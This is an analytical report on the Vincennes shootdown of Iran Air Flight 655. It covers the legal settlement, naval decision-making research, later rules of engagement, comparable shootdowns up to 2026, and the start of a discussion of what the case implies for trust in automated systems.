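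An honest mistake still leaves open who should bear the loss. If a reasonable belief in an attack makes the shot lawful, the state has done nothing wrong and owes the victims nothing as of right. The argument for this rule is the same as for judging Rogers by what he knew at the time. But the Charter refers to an attack that occurs, not one that someone reasonably believes is coming. On that wording, the United States might be responsible for the deaths even if the mistake spared Rogers from punishment. This reading is fairer to the passengers, who could not have corrected the mistake, and would give governments a reason to prevent such errors even when each officer had behaved reasonably.

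Iran added that airliners previously shot down by other states had strayed into foreign airspace, whereas Flight 655 was over Iran's own waters and the Vincennes was the intruder. The United States had condemned those earlier shootdowns, which made its position awkward, although an aircraft's lawful route does not by itself show what the ship's crew believed about it.

The United States also argued that the law of armed conflict, rather than the Montreal Convention, governed the incident. Under that law, the main questions would have been whether the crew took reasonable care to check their target and whether the expected harm was excessive. Iran replied that the two countries had not been in an armed conflict, though it also accused American forces of a sustained campaign on Iraq's behalf. Each government described the fighting in terms that suited the treaties it wanted to use or avoid.

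### The settlement

The court never ruled on these questions. It had set a hearing on the American objections for 12 September 1994, but in August the two governments asked it to postpone because they were negotiating, according to the overview in the International Court of Justice's *Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988*.

The United States and Iran argued about compensation from the start. The United States offered money to the victims' families soon after the shootdown, and many families outside Iran accepted. It accused Iran of preventing its own citizens from accepting. Iran replied that the United States had refused to deal with its government and had treated its involvement as "interference". Of the 290 dead, 254 were Iranian and 36 came from five other countries. Sixty-five of the passengers were children or infants.

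On 22 February 1996 the two governments told the court they had reached an agreement "in full and final settlement". The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, an average of about $243,000 per victim. It paid *ex gratia*, meaning voluntarily rather than as a legal debt, and admitted no liability. Reagan had sent Iran a note expressing deep regret in 1988, but the United States never formally apologised.

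The president of the court removed the case from its list the same day. The judges had not ruled on whether Rogers's mistake could count as self-defence, or even on whether they had the power to decide.

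## Changes to displays, training and self-defence rules after 1988

Fogarty had advised the navy to improve its displays, study stress and keep the rules of engagement unchanged. The navy followed his advice on displays and stress through a research programme that lasted about nine years. The Joint Chiefs of Staff replaced the American military's general rules of engagement in 1994, but captains kept the authority to fire when they themselves judged intent to be hostile.

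### The questions behind TADMUS

The Office of Naval Research sponsored the programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Its researchers wanted to know how officers work out whether an approaching aircraft is a threat, where they go wrong, and whether better displays and training would help. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) cites the incidents involving the Stark and the Vincennes as the two events that prompted the work.

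They wrongly write that the Stark's captain, Brindel, decided not to engage the aircraft, and they give the number of dead as 27 instead of 37. Brindel made no decision because his watch officers had not kept him informed, while Rogers relied on false reports when he decided to fire. The error about Brindel matters because the failure on both ships began before the information reached the captain, whereas much of the TADMUS research examined what senior officers do with information once they have it.

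The emphasis on stress was also disputed. Five psychologists had told Congress that "predictable failings of human judgment under intense stress", made worse by complex technology, contributed to the shootdown. Dotterway thought investigators had overrated stress and wanted the navy to analyse such accidents as failures of a whole system, so that it would spend money on the "real" problem rather than an "apparent" one. The programme partly met this objection in practice, because its researchers traced many errors to the ordinary limits of memory and attention.

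### How officers judge intent

Earlier decision aids assumed that an officer would list every option, give each consideration a weight, score the options and add up the totals. Officers don't have time for this when an aircraft is a few minutes away. Hutchins and colleagues relied instead on research into how experienced people make decisions in their normal work, including a 1993 analysis by Kaempf, Wolf and Miller of 14 real incidents involving command-level officers of Aegis cruisers.

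Kaempf's team identified 183 decisions in those incidents. In 103 of them, the officers were working out what was going on. In about 87 per cent of those, they used feature matching, comparing the situation with ones they remembered. A good match suggests what the pilot probably wants, which signs to watch, what should happen next and which response worked before.

In the other 13 per cent they used story generation. When facts are missing or seem to contradict each other, an officer builds an explanation that links what is known, much as jurors do with the evidence at a trial. Research on jurors suggests that people's confidence in a story depends on how much of the evidence it covers, how well its parts fit together, whether it is the only good story available, and how closely it matches one of the possible decisions.

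This helps to explain what happened on the Vincennes. The story of an attacking F-14 fit the evidence well, but so did the story of an airliner climbing towards Dubai. An officer who asks only whether his own story fits the evidence can explain away almost anything. If he also asks how well the rival story fits, he is making the comparison that Bayes's rule requires.

The remaining 80 decisions were about what to do. The officers compared several options in only 5 per cent of cases. Only 20 of the 80 were meant as a final course of action. The other 60 were preparation, like the Coontz's early radio call and turn. The officers made them to get more information, manage their resources or improve their tactical position. These figures do not measure how often the officers were right.

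### The simulated air-defence trials

To find out where officers went wrong, the researchers built a laboratory with six consoles that imitated those in a cruiser's combat information centre. Twelve serving naval officers worked in six pairs, one as captain and the other as tactical action officer. Naval personnel working with the researchers played the supporting roles of air-warfare coordinator, identification supervisor, tactical information coordinator and electronic warfare supervisor.

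After about an hour and a half of training, each pair went through four scenarios of about 25 minutes. Each scenario had 11 to 14 contacts that needed attention, plus background traffic. The researchers deliberately made the scenarios ambiguous by including aircraft of uncertain origin and intent that might not answer warnings. They recorded everything the teams said, filmed the two officers' screens, and counted errors that might lead to deaths or serious political embarrassment.

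The teams made an average of 14 such errors, apparently in each 25-minute run, with a range of nine to 22. They carried out about half of the actions the rules of engagement required. Three naval experts ranked the error counts in nearly the same order, with an agreement score of 0.93 out of 1.

Most of the errors were failures to act. Officers did not send a required warning, missed a change in an aircraft's movements or transponder replies, or took no defensive measure when an approaching aircraft was close enough to fire. The researchers classed another large group as "loss of situation awareness", meaning the officers no longer had an accurate picture of events.

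| Error within that group | Share |
|---|---|
| Failing to take a required action, for example because an officer forgot or confused a contact | 45% |
| Giving a wrong warning, often to an aircraft still in its own country's airspace | 29% |
| Other wrong actions, such as locking a fire-control radar onto such an aircraft | 16% |
| Making a wrong report | 7% |
| Wrongly engaging an aircraft | 3% |

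The two cases in the last row both involved F-1 Mirages, the type of aircraft the navy believed had hit the Stark. The researchers counted these cases as errors because one team had not identified its aircraft and the other had neither warned its aircraft nor locked a radar onto it, though they did not necessarily think it was wrong to shoot.

The trials are good evidence that experienced officers lose track of events when they have a dozen contacts to follow. They are weaker evidence about stress, because every team faced demanding scenarios and there was no calm version for comparison. The sample was also small. The scoring mostly rewarded officers for carrying out required steps, so the crew of the Vincennes, who sent repeated warnings and tried to lock on their radar, might have scored fairly well despite shooting down an airliner.

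The choice of participants also limited the experiment. On 3 July a petty officer wrongly reported that the aircraft was descending, and the coordinator above him did not correct the report. In the laboratory, the researchers' own staff filled both positions, so the experiment could test how a captain responded to a report but not why an operator might come to believe that a climbing aircraft was descending.

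### The decision aid

In *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (1996), Morrison, Kelly and colleagues concluded from the baseline tests that existing systems served experienced officers poorly. They built a six-module prototype designed around feature matching and story generation.

The track history module showed graphically how a contact's speed, altitude, course and range had changed over time. On existing consoles, an officer had to remember, for example, that a contact had been at 14,000 feet a minute earlier, read its current altitude of 10,000 feet, and subtract. He might have to do this for three or four contacts at once. The new display let him see the descent at a glance.

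The trend in altitude is particularly useful because a single reading is often inconclusive. According to Hutchins and colleagues, officers generally did not regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as a threat and worried more about one below 10,000. They needed other evidence to judge an aircraft between those heights. Flight 655 was in that range for almost all of its last two minutes, so its altitude was ambiguous, but its steady climb was good evidence against an attack.

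Changes in speed are less helpful for telling attackers from airliners, because officers can read either an increase or a decrease as hostile. The crew of the Vincennes counted an increase as a sign of attack, and an officer might see a low-flying aircraft that slows down as a threat because its pilot could be taking better aim. Speed is therefore of little use unless officers also know what is normal. A module that compared a contact with normal behaviour could have helped. With the right figures, it would have shown that Flight 655's speed in the climb suited an Airbus better than an Iranian F-14.

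For ambiguous contacts, officers could compare several explanations and see the evidence behind each. A "basis for assessment" module highlighted missing data. Keeping rival explanations visible was the best answer to the problem of officers explaining away evidence that did not fit. The "response manager" showed officers which actions to take, when to take them and which they had already taken. Another part of the display ranked contacts by priority and gave alerts, but officers still decided whether to fire.

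Some of these features could have made matters worse on 3 July. The track history also showed the area within which the contact could launch its weapons. The computer would presumably have needed the aircraft type to draw this area, so an airliner mislabelled "F-14" might have appeared with a fighter's missile range around it. Prompts tied to distance might also have encouraged a captain to treat the next step as due simply because the aircraft had come closer. The graph could have helped only those advisers who looked at it.

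These benefits were predictions by Hutchins and colleagues, who were still running trials of officers working with and without the aid. They planned to compare errors, awareness of the situation and communication. Researchers in the programme later reported that they had demonstrated separate effects of decision support and training on teams' performance, and had spent its last two years testing the two together. This was their assessment of their own work, and it does not give the size of either effect. *A Benchmark Usability Study of the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, a thesis by Schmorrow, a naval officer, recommended changes to make the aid easier to use.

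In 1996 the aid was a laboratory prototype. These papers do not describe any ship using it at sea, so they are not evidence that it changed how crews fought.

### Training the team

Fixing the way people on the Vincennes passed on information required training, because displays could not do it. Officers in the laboratory made several similar errors: they gave orders without naming the weapon or the contact, or reported actions they had not taken.

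Closed-loop reporting is a standard remedy for misheard reports. The speaker says whom he is addressing and which contact he means, the listener repeats the message, and the speaker confirms or corrects it. On 3 July, a report of "4131, altitude 12,000, climbing", repeated back by the adviser, would have made it harder to confuse range with altitude or one aircraft with another. But the procedure only ensures that the listener has heard the report correctly. If an operator misreads his console, the listener will repeat the mistake and the operator will confirm it, unless the listener also checks the report against a display.

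Crews also need to practise challenging a superior's view. The call "possible COMAIR" would have been more useful if it had included the evidence and a request, such as "4131 is climbing through 9,000 feet, check altitude before firing". Captains need this training as much as their juniors do, because a challenge achieves nothing if the captain only acknowledges it.

By the late 1990s, budget cuts, smaller crews and more overseas operations had led the navy to do more of its training aboard ship. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris described a TADMUS trainer designed for these conditions, an interactive, self-paced course that taught facts and procedures for tactical decisions. Such a course is a practical way to teach what a transponder code means, but it is less suited to practising how to interrupt a captain during combat.

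In one experiment with combat teams, training significantly affected their performance, but there was no conclusive evidence that the level of stress did. This supports the decision to invest in training. It also gives some support to Dotterway's doubts, although laboratory stress is a poor substitute for the stress of combat.

### The Standing Rules of Engagement

Rogers had worked under rules written for the Gulf. The American military also had general rules that applied worldwide, known in 1988 as the Peacetime Rules of Engagement. After a clash between American fighters and Libyan aircraft, some critics suspected that the United States had adopted a new standard for opening fire. A 1989 U.S. Naval Institute article countered that the pilots' rules on hostile intent and self-defence had essentially followed the Peacetime Rules.

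In 1994 the Joint Chiefs replaced these rules with Standing Rules of Engagement, which allowed American forces to defend themselves after a hostile act or when there was "clear evidence of hostile intent". An encyclopedia article, *Rules of Engagement*, says the change followed an extensive review. It also lists ambiguous rules among the causes of the Vincennes disaster, an explanation Fogarty had not accepted.

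New editions followed in January 2000 and June 2005. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic (2016) cited a report that further revisions were planned, but an army lawyers' handbook chapter, *Rules of Engagement* (2020), still listed the 2005 edition as current. The Department of Defense (2023) released the 2005 text with many passages removed. The table compares this text with the rules that applied to Rogers.

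| | Gulf rules, 1988 | Standing Rules, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile intent | The threat of imminent attack | The threat of imminent force, or of force to stop American forces carrying out their mission |
| Commander's position | An "inherent right and responsibility" to act | An "inherent right and obligation" to defend the unit |
| Warning | Warn before firing, with further steps if there is no answer | Warn and allow a withdrawal when time and circumstances permit |
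| Amount of force | Necessary and proportional | Enough to respond decisively, and no more than that requires |
| Pursuit | Only while the attacker remains an imminent threat | Only while hostile acts or hostile intent continue |

The 2005 rules also explain when a use of force is imminent. A commander must assess "all facts and circumstances known to U.S. forces at the time", and commanders at any level may make this assessment. Under the rules, "imminent does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous", so a captain can act before an attacker is in position to fire.

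The reference to facts known to American forces could be read more strictly than it first appears. The Vincennes's consoles showed the correct altitude, and operators on the Sides had recognised a civil code. If American forces are considered to have known these facts, a captain who overlooks them has not assessed all the facts. This reading would address the weakness in the 1988 verdict, which allowed each officer to excuse himself by pointing to the person who had informed him. The drafters probably intended a less strict standard, since a commander cannot weigh a fact that nobody has given him.

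The 2005 text includes examples, for naval forces, of behaviour that might show hostile intent, with the caution that "no list of actions will, in all cases, define hostile intent". One example concerns aircraft capable of carrying missiles, but the released copy breaks off before the description of what such an aircraft would have to do.

The chapter on air operations is more protective of airliners. Before using force against an aircraft in self-defence, commanders should consider how hard it is to identify the aircraft, whether civil aircraft are present, and whether the crew may be lost, in distress or no longer in control. They should try to identify unknown aircraft by any available means, including checking flight plans and, when feasible, sending up an aircraft to look. These instructions address some of the failures of 3 July. But the chapter is meant for forces conducting air operations,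 and a cruiser's captain would turn first to the one on maritime operations. It also leaves the commander free to fire after considering these factors.

### Who may limit self-defence

The clearest restriction in the 2005 edition applied to people below the commander. Earlier editions had defined unit and individual self-defence separately. The drafters combined them to make clear that an individual's right is not absolute. A unit's commander may limit the use of force in self-defence by anyone serving as part of the unit.

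The 2005 rules confirm the control that Rogers already had, as a warship's captain, over who could release weapons. They would not require a captain to get a second opinion before using that authority himself.

His superiors can restrict how he carries out his mission, but those restrictions do not affect his right and obligation to defend his unit. A commander who restricts rules approved by the Secretary of Defense must report this to the Secretary as soon as practicable. Commanders must therefore report and explain added caution, which is consistent with the lesson the navy drew from the Stark. Elsewhere, the drafters wrote that good rules and training should "avoid any hesitation" over whether and how to use force.

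### Whether captains kept their discretion

The written rules left captains the discretion that Rogers had, and the 2005 version widened it somewhat. Hostile intent could now include a threat to interfere with a mission, and an attack could count as imminent without being immediate. The rules gave no figure for how sure a commander must be. Given the reports he received, Rogers could also have fired under the 2005 rules. The navy responded to the disaster mainly by looking for ways to give captains better information.

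Ground troops who apply a broad definition of hostile intent can end up killing civilians. In the 2004 battle for Fallujah in Iraq, American Marines had instructions to treat anyone openly carrying arms as showing hostile intent unless there was evidence to the contrary. This resembled the order to label every aircraft from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", but went further by allowing the Marines to attack. Gaston (2017) found that troops in Afghanistan killed civilians who came too close to a checkpoint, ran away or tended irrigation ditches. One investigator told her that the American use of self-defence and hostile intent was "one of the main drivers" of civilian casualties in 2011 and 2012. The Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021) partly attributed soldiers' poor understanding of self-defence to imprecise definitions in the 2005 rules.

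The comparison with a soldier at a checkpoint has limits, because a captain at sea usually has better sensors and more time to use them. A narrower rule would also have drawbacks. Gaston notes that very narrow views of self-defence, common in Europe, can leave soldiers unable to respond to ambiguous threats. NATO's rules define an imminent attack as one that is "manifest, instant, and overwhelming". Under a test that strict, the Stark's officers might have had no right to fire at the Iraqi aircraft before it launched its first missile.

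## Later shootdowns under self-defence authority, 2003 to 2026

Since 1988, crews with newer equipment have shot down other harmless aircraft because they believed they were under attack. Official inquiries into three of these cases, one of them Iranian, describe who could fire, what the crew expected and which checks failed.

### The Tornado over Kuwait, March 2003

Late on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, an American army crew used a Patriot missile to shoot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. Another Patriot crew shot down an American navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado did not cover the second shootdown.

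The Patriot is a ground-based system whose computer sorts radar contacts by type. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence.

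The Vincennes crew misidentified an aircraft that the ship's computers had tracked correctly. In Kuwait, by contrast, the computer misidentified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and the army had trained the crew to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The computer's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered the many types in use around the world, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent to the base. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have.

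Rogers believed the aircraft was an F-14, so he still had two lives to weigh against firing. A missile carries nobody, so a crew who accepted that their target was a missile had no reason to hold fire while there was any chance of being hit.

The missing IFF reply was weaker evidence than it seemed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that friendly aircraft make 300 return flights past a battery, the transponder fails on one flight in 100, and the enemy fires one anti-radiation missile in the same period. The crew would then meet three silent friendly aircraft for every missile. Broad criteria make this worse because the computer will classify more of the silent aircraft as missiles based on their flight paths.

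The Tornado's crew did not know that their transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for Mode I, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, though a transponder without power might not have answered in that mode either.

The battery was also working largely alone because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. It could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

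Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified it when its flight path changed. Rogers waited about 80 seconds, but was wrongly told that Flight 655 was diving. Waiting therefore helps only if the crew or their equipment recheck the identification in that time.

American and British investigators agreed that the crew had followed their rules, but the Americans put more weight on the broken transponder. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that United States Central Command, the regional headquarters, blamed the failed transponder for the misidentification and found that the crew had complied with procedures. The British board listed the rules as a contributory factor because they were "not robust enough" to stop a crew from engaging a friendly aircraft in self-defence. Fogarty had recommended no change to Rogers's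 rules. The British finding is more useful because a crew can follow flawed rules correctly and still shoot down a friendly aircraft.

### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, January 2020

On 8 January 2020 an air-defence unit of the Iranian Revolutionary Guard, the force whose boats had fought the Vincennes, shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after it took off from Tehran. All 176 people on board died. Iran had just launched missiles at American positions in Iraq, and its forces expected a counterstrike.

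According to a report by Iran's civil aviation authority, covered by World of Aviation, commanders raised the alert level at about 4 a.m. and the military took over authorising flights before take-off. The authority said the crew of a Tor M-1 mobile missile launcher had moved it without realigning it properly. The airliner was flying on a heading of 309 degrees, roughly north-west, but the operator's equipment showed 056, roughly north-east, so the airliner seemed to be coming from the south-west.

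Canada, which lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents, set up a team of public servants with access to classified intelligence. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) presents the team's findings. The team judged a misalignment likely and calculated that an error of 105 degrees would make an aircraft leaving the airport appear to approach from the direction of Iraq. Iran's two headings are 107 degrees apart, so the two accounts closely agree on the size of the error.

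According to the final Iranian report, as quoted in Travel Radar's *Canada questions accident report on shot down UIA aircraft in Tehran*, the operator tried to warn his command centre, but the message did not get through. He fired without an answer, although World of Aviation reports that the procedures forbade firing if he could not reach the centre.

If that is true, the operator, unlike Rogers, did not have authority in advance to fire. The Canadian team knew of nothing that contradicted this account. They thought Iran had probably delegated authority to lower levels than usual that night, but that this operator was very unlikely to have had permission to launch without approval. He was still able to fire without it. A rule that requires approval protects an airliner only if the operator obeys it or cannot physically launch without approval. In a real attack, however, an enemy who cut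 communications would prevent every crew that obeyed the rule from firing.

The Iranian military authorised Flight 752 at 6:10 a.m., two minutes before it departed, so someone in the military knew that an airliner was about to leave, but this did not prevent the operator from firing. In the Vincennes case in 1988, Less's headquarters had likewise held the airline schedules without using them.

Iran's report blamed the operator's errors. Canada's Forensic Team accepted that he had played a key part but put more of the blame on those above him. According to its *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, standard air-defence practice is for the unit to exchange information steadily with its command. The directions on the launcher's display would then probably not have matched those sent by the command, which should have noticed the mismatch and warned the operator.

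The longer the launcher was misaligned, the more chances the command had to catch the error. Iran said the error arose when the unit was moved 100 metres at 4:54 a.m., 78 minutes before the flight left, and that the unit was then on standby until 6:07. Canada's Forensic Team thought the unit had probably been operating for six hours without anyone correcting the misalignment. The team called Iran's version unsubstantiated, but its missile experts accepted that the misalignment would have been harder to spot if standby meant turning the radar off.

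Four other airliners had taken off immediately before Flight 752. If the radar was on and misaligned throughout, the operator had presumably seen similar false approaches and held fire, so the misalignment alone would not explain the launch well. If the radar was off until 6:07, Flight 752 may have been the first airliner he saw on the wrong heading. Iran could settle this by releasing the unit's records.

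Both governments had a stake in the findings, since Iran had reason to confine the blame to a junior operator and Canada was seeking compensation for the victims' families. The Canadian team also had no access to the crash site or the people involved, but its criticism of the open airspace is persuasive without the secret evidence. Iran put missile units on high alert beside an international airport, kept the airport open and did not warn the airlines. In 2020 Iran controlled both the missiles and the airport, whereas in 1988 the Americans did the shooting and Iran controlled the airport, so each could say that the other should have kept Flight 655 away.

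### The USS Gettysburg, December 2024

The cruiser USS Gettysburg belonged to the same class as the Vincennes and also used Aegis. In December 2024 it coordinated air defence for the ships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, much as Rogers had done for the American force in the Gulf. The Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen, had tried to attack American naval forces more than 200 times since October 2023, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

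The Gettysburg entered the Red Sea on 18 December. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had operated with the carrier's group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown, and that its crew took no part in planning the air strikes launched against the Houthis on the evening of the 21st. The Houthis replied with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. Commanders then switched some of the attacking jets to defending the ships. The change surprised the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to say so.

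As the last jets came back to land, the Gettysburg's crew believed that all friendly aircraft were already aboard the carrier. Two of the main systems that could have corrected this belief were unreliable. Link 16, the data network through which friendly forces share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship's IFF equipment had been failing for weeks, and the people on watch did not know it. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before firing.

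The crew labelled the returning jets "unknown" and then mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles. At about 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time they fired one missile at each of two F/A-18s. The two men in the first jet watched the missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. The second missile burned out and passed one or two aircraft-lengths behind its target. The crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

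Under command by negation, the cruiser could act unless officers on the carrier overruled it. A superior's silence therefore lets an action proceed, even if he is silent because he has not understood what is happening. The group's military lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what the crew had identified as a missile, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the carrier's battle watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The two launches came about a minute apart, so a faster order could at best have kept the cruiser from firing on the second jet.

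Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more detailed account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote it before the navy released its investigation and relied on unnamed sources, so his details need caution. He says the standing instruction during the attack was to shoot anything "not positively identified as friendly", which resembles the Gulf order to assume that unknown aircraft from Iran were enemies. The missile system would not fire at an aircraft that returned the correct encrypted code, but a software fault delayed some of the replies. An automatic safeguard like this cannot protect a friendly aircraft if it treats a delayed or lost reply as no reply.

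According to Eyer, several people had correctly identified the jet as friendly. One operator on the cruiser received a friendly code from it before the helicopter landing interrupted the radar track. Another recognised the jet's radar signal but reported it by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck in the computer. Someone on the carrier said over the air-defence radio that the jet was friendly but did not keep repeating it. By contrast, the officer who called "possible COMAIR" on the Vincennes did reach his captain.

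U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser among the causes, meaning that crew members did not challenge a mistaken decision firmly enough to stop it.

### Why the navy judged Hodges more harshly than Rogers

Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently. The Gettysburg investigators called Hodges's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", as reported in Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). Both captains believed they were under attack and relied on crews who had misidentified an aircraft.

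Much of the difference lies in the test the investigators applied. Fogarty had judged Rogers on information that was available to Rogers and that he used, whereas the later investigators judged Hodges's decision against the "totality of information available" to him. They also held that Hodges could have understood and dealt with his ship's faulty equipment and poorly prepared watch. Under the later test, a captain cannot excuse a mistaken belief merely by showing that it came from his crew. He must also have made a reasonable effort to find out whether his crew and equipment could be trusted.

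Under that test, Fogarty would have had to count the altitude on the adviser's console against the decision to fire, and perhaps against Rogers, who had weakened the checks on the operators when he reorganised the watch. Rogers would still have had a better defence than Hodges on one point, because his transponder equipment had no known history of failure and he had no network meant to tell him where Iranian airliners were.

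The facts also made it easier to find against Hodges. He was coordinating air defence beside an American carrier, where returning American jets were a normal sight. No foreign government was demanding compensation, whereas criticism of Rogers would have helped Iran's case. Two incidents are too few to show how much each difference mattered, or whether the navy has adopted a stricter standard in general.

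The number of lives at risk does not explain the harsher verdict. By the earlier calculation, a captain who feared a loss like the Stark's could justify firing at a two-man aircraft if there was a 5 per cent chance that it would attack successfully. But a captain who fired at every contact just above that threshold would destroy up to 19 harmless aircraft for each attack he prevented. No carrier group could operate that way, so a captain defending one needs stronger evidence than he would if only the number of lives mattered.

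The investigators also assigned responsibility more widely than Fogarty had, finding that crew members throughout the chain of command bore some blame, including for relying too much on the ship's technology. According to Air Force Times, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the risk building up in the carrier group. Less's superiors had made no comparable admission in 1988.

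The verdict's consequences for Hodges are unclear. Air Force Times says the navy relieved him in January 2025, but The Washington Times (2025) describes this as the end of a normal two-year tour and notes that the censored report does not say whether the navy fired him for cause. Officials told reporters that they had taken action against those involved but refused to give details. They did say that the navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and had found that the IFF problem affected other types of ship.

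### Three American fighters over Kuwait, March 2026

On 2 March 2026, during an Iranian air attack, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es fighting in the war against Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. The United States said it was investigating the cause (Associated Press, *US Says Kuwait Mistakenly Shot Down 3 American Fighter Jets*, 2026). By September, the US Congressional Research Service was counting the jets as friendly-fire losses (Valduga, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, 2026).

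The Wall Street Journal's sources said a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot fired three missiles at the jets, according to Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification*. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026), a Romanian summary of the same reporting, adds that Kuwaiti forces were on maximum alert and declared the jets hostile when they appeared on radar.

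If this is right, it complicates Fogarty's view that sending someone up to look was the surest way to identify an aircraft. A fighter pilot can identify an aircraft by sight only if he gets close enough before firing and the radar operators have not already convinced him of what it is. But press accounts from unnamed sources cannot establish who authorised the shots or what the pilot saw, so the comparison below excludes the incident.

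### The four cases compared

| | Vincennes, 1988 | Patriot battery, 2003 | Flight 752, 2020 | Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft destroyed | Airliner, 290 dead | British Tornado, 2 dead | Airliner, 176 dead | American F/A-18, none dead |
| What the crew thought it was | A diving F-14 | An anti-radiation missile | A hostile target heading for Tehran | An anti-ship cruise missile |
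| Who could fire | Captain or tactical action officer | Battery crew, in self-defence | Operator, but only with approval | Captain, unless the carrier's staff overruled him |
| Time to decide | About 3 minutes 40 seconds for the captain | About one minute | A few minutes at most after take-off | Short, as full radar coverage had only just returned |
| What they expected | Fighters joining the gunboat battle | Iraqi missiles | An American counterstrike | More Houthi missiles |
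| What misled them | A military code and a false report of descent | The computer's label and a silent transponder | A misaligned launcher | Faulty IFF and a belief that all jets had landed |
| Check that failed | Nobody read the altitude | Poor contact with headquarters | No answer from command | Nobody pressed the warnings |
| Official judgement | Prudent | Crew within the rules; British board faulted the rules | Iran blamed the operator; Canada also blamed his superiors | Neither reasonable nor prudent |

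In all four cases, somebody on the same side had, or could have had, information that pointed to a harmless aircraft, but it did not reach the shooter in a form that stopped him. The shooters also expected an attack, and had good reason to. The arrangements for permission to fire differed much more. Rogers had authority in advance and asked anyway, the Patriot crew could fire on their own, and the Iranian operator was supposed to get approval. These cases therefore do not show that giving authority in advance caused the deaths, or that requiring approval would have prevented them.

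These shootdowns also cannot show how often the same authority saves lives, because each is known for having gone wrong. Judging the authority fairly would require counts of attackers stopped, attackers missed, harmless aircraft destroyed and harmless aircraft left alone. The shootdowns are all cases of harmless aircraft destroyed, and the attack on the Stark is a case of an attacker missed. Governments seldom hold a public inquiry into the other two outcomes, when a crew correctly shoots down a missile or lets an airliner pass.

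According to Station HYPO's account, the Gettysburg's group had successfully countered attack drones and cruise missiles in the hour before the mistake. Eyer does not say which ships fired or who made each decision, so this shows that quick defensive action worked that night, but not that every captain acted without asking permission. The figure of more than 200 attempted Houthi attacks cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because it counts enemy attempts rather than decisions to fire.

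Less than a day before the F-15Es were lost, defences in Kuwait failed to stop an Iranian drone, which hit an American command post at a port and killed six soldiers. An army review found that radar had not detected the drone, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). Soldiers had left their bunkers after an all-clear about 20 minutes before the strike. Wider authority to fire would not have helped, because nobody had seen the drone, but the deaths gave defenders in Kuwait a reason to fear missing the next one.

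Choosing only failures also makes it hard to tell which conditions are dangerous. Most of these accounts include high alert and a recent attack, but so would accounts of many successful defences. The Gettysburg's IFF had been unreliable for weeks without a shootdown. Investigators would have to compare the night of the shootdown with the nights when the same crew, using the same faulty equipment, let their own aircraft land to find out how much such a fault raises the risk.

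## What the case is used to argue about automated weapons and AI agents

Writers on automated weapons still cite the loss of Flight 655, but they draw opposite lessons from it. Some say the Vincennes crew trusted a machine too much, and conclude that weapons need closer human control. Others say the crew ignored correct information from a machine, and conclude that human control was the weak point.

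### Too much trust or too little

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) argue that the crew trusted Aegis too little. They write that the system "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output under extreme stress. They use the case to illustrate algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a computer's advice in favour of one's own judgement.

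Aegis never identified the aircraft as an airliner, so accounts that say the crew rejected such a message are wrong. The system held the aircraft's correct altitude and civil transponder code, but it could not recognise aircraft types, and fighters can send a civil code too. The adviser never looked at the altitude reading, so he did not reject that either. The tactical information coordinator came closest to rejecting correct data, when his own check of the transponder did not change his mind.

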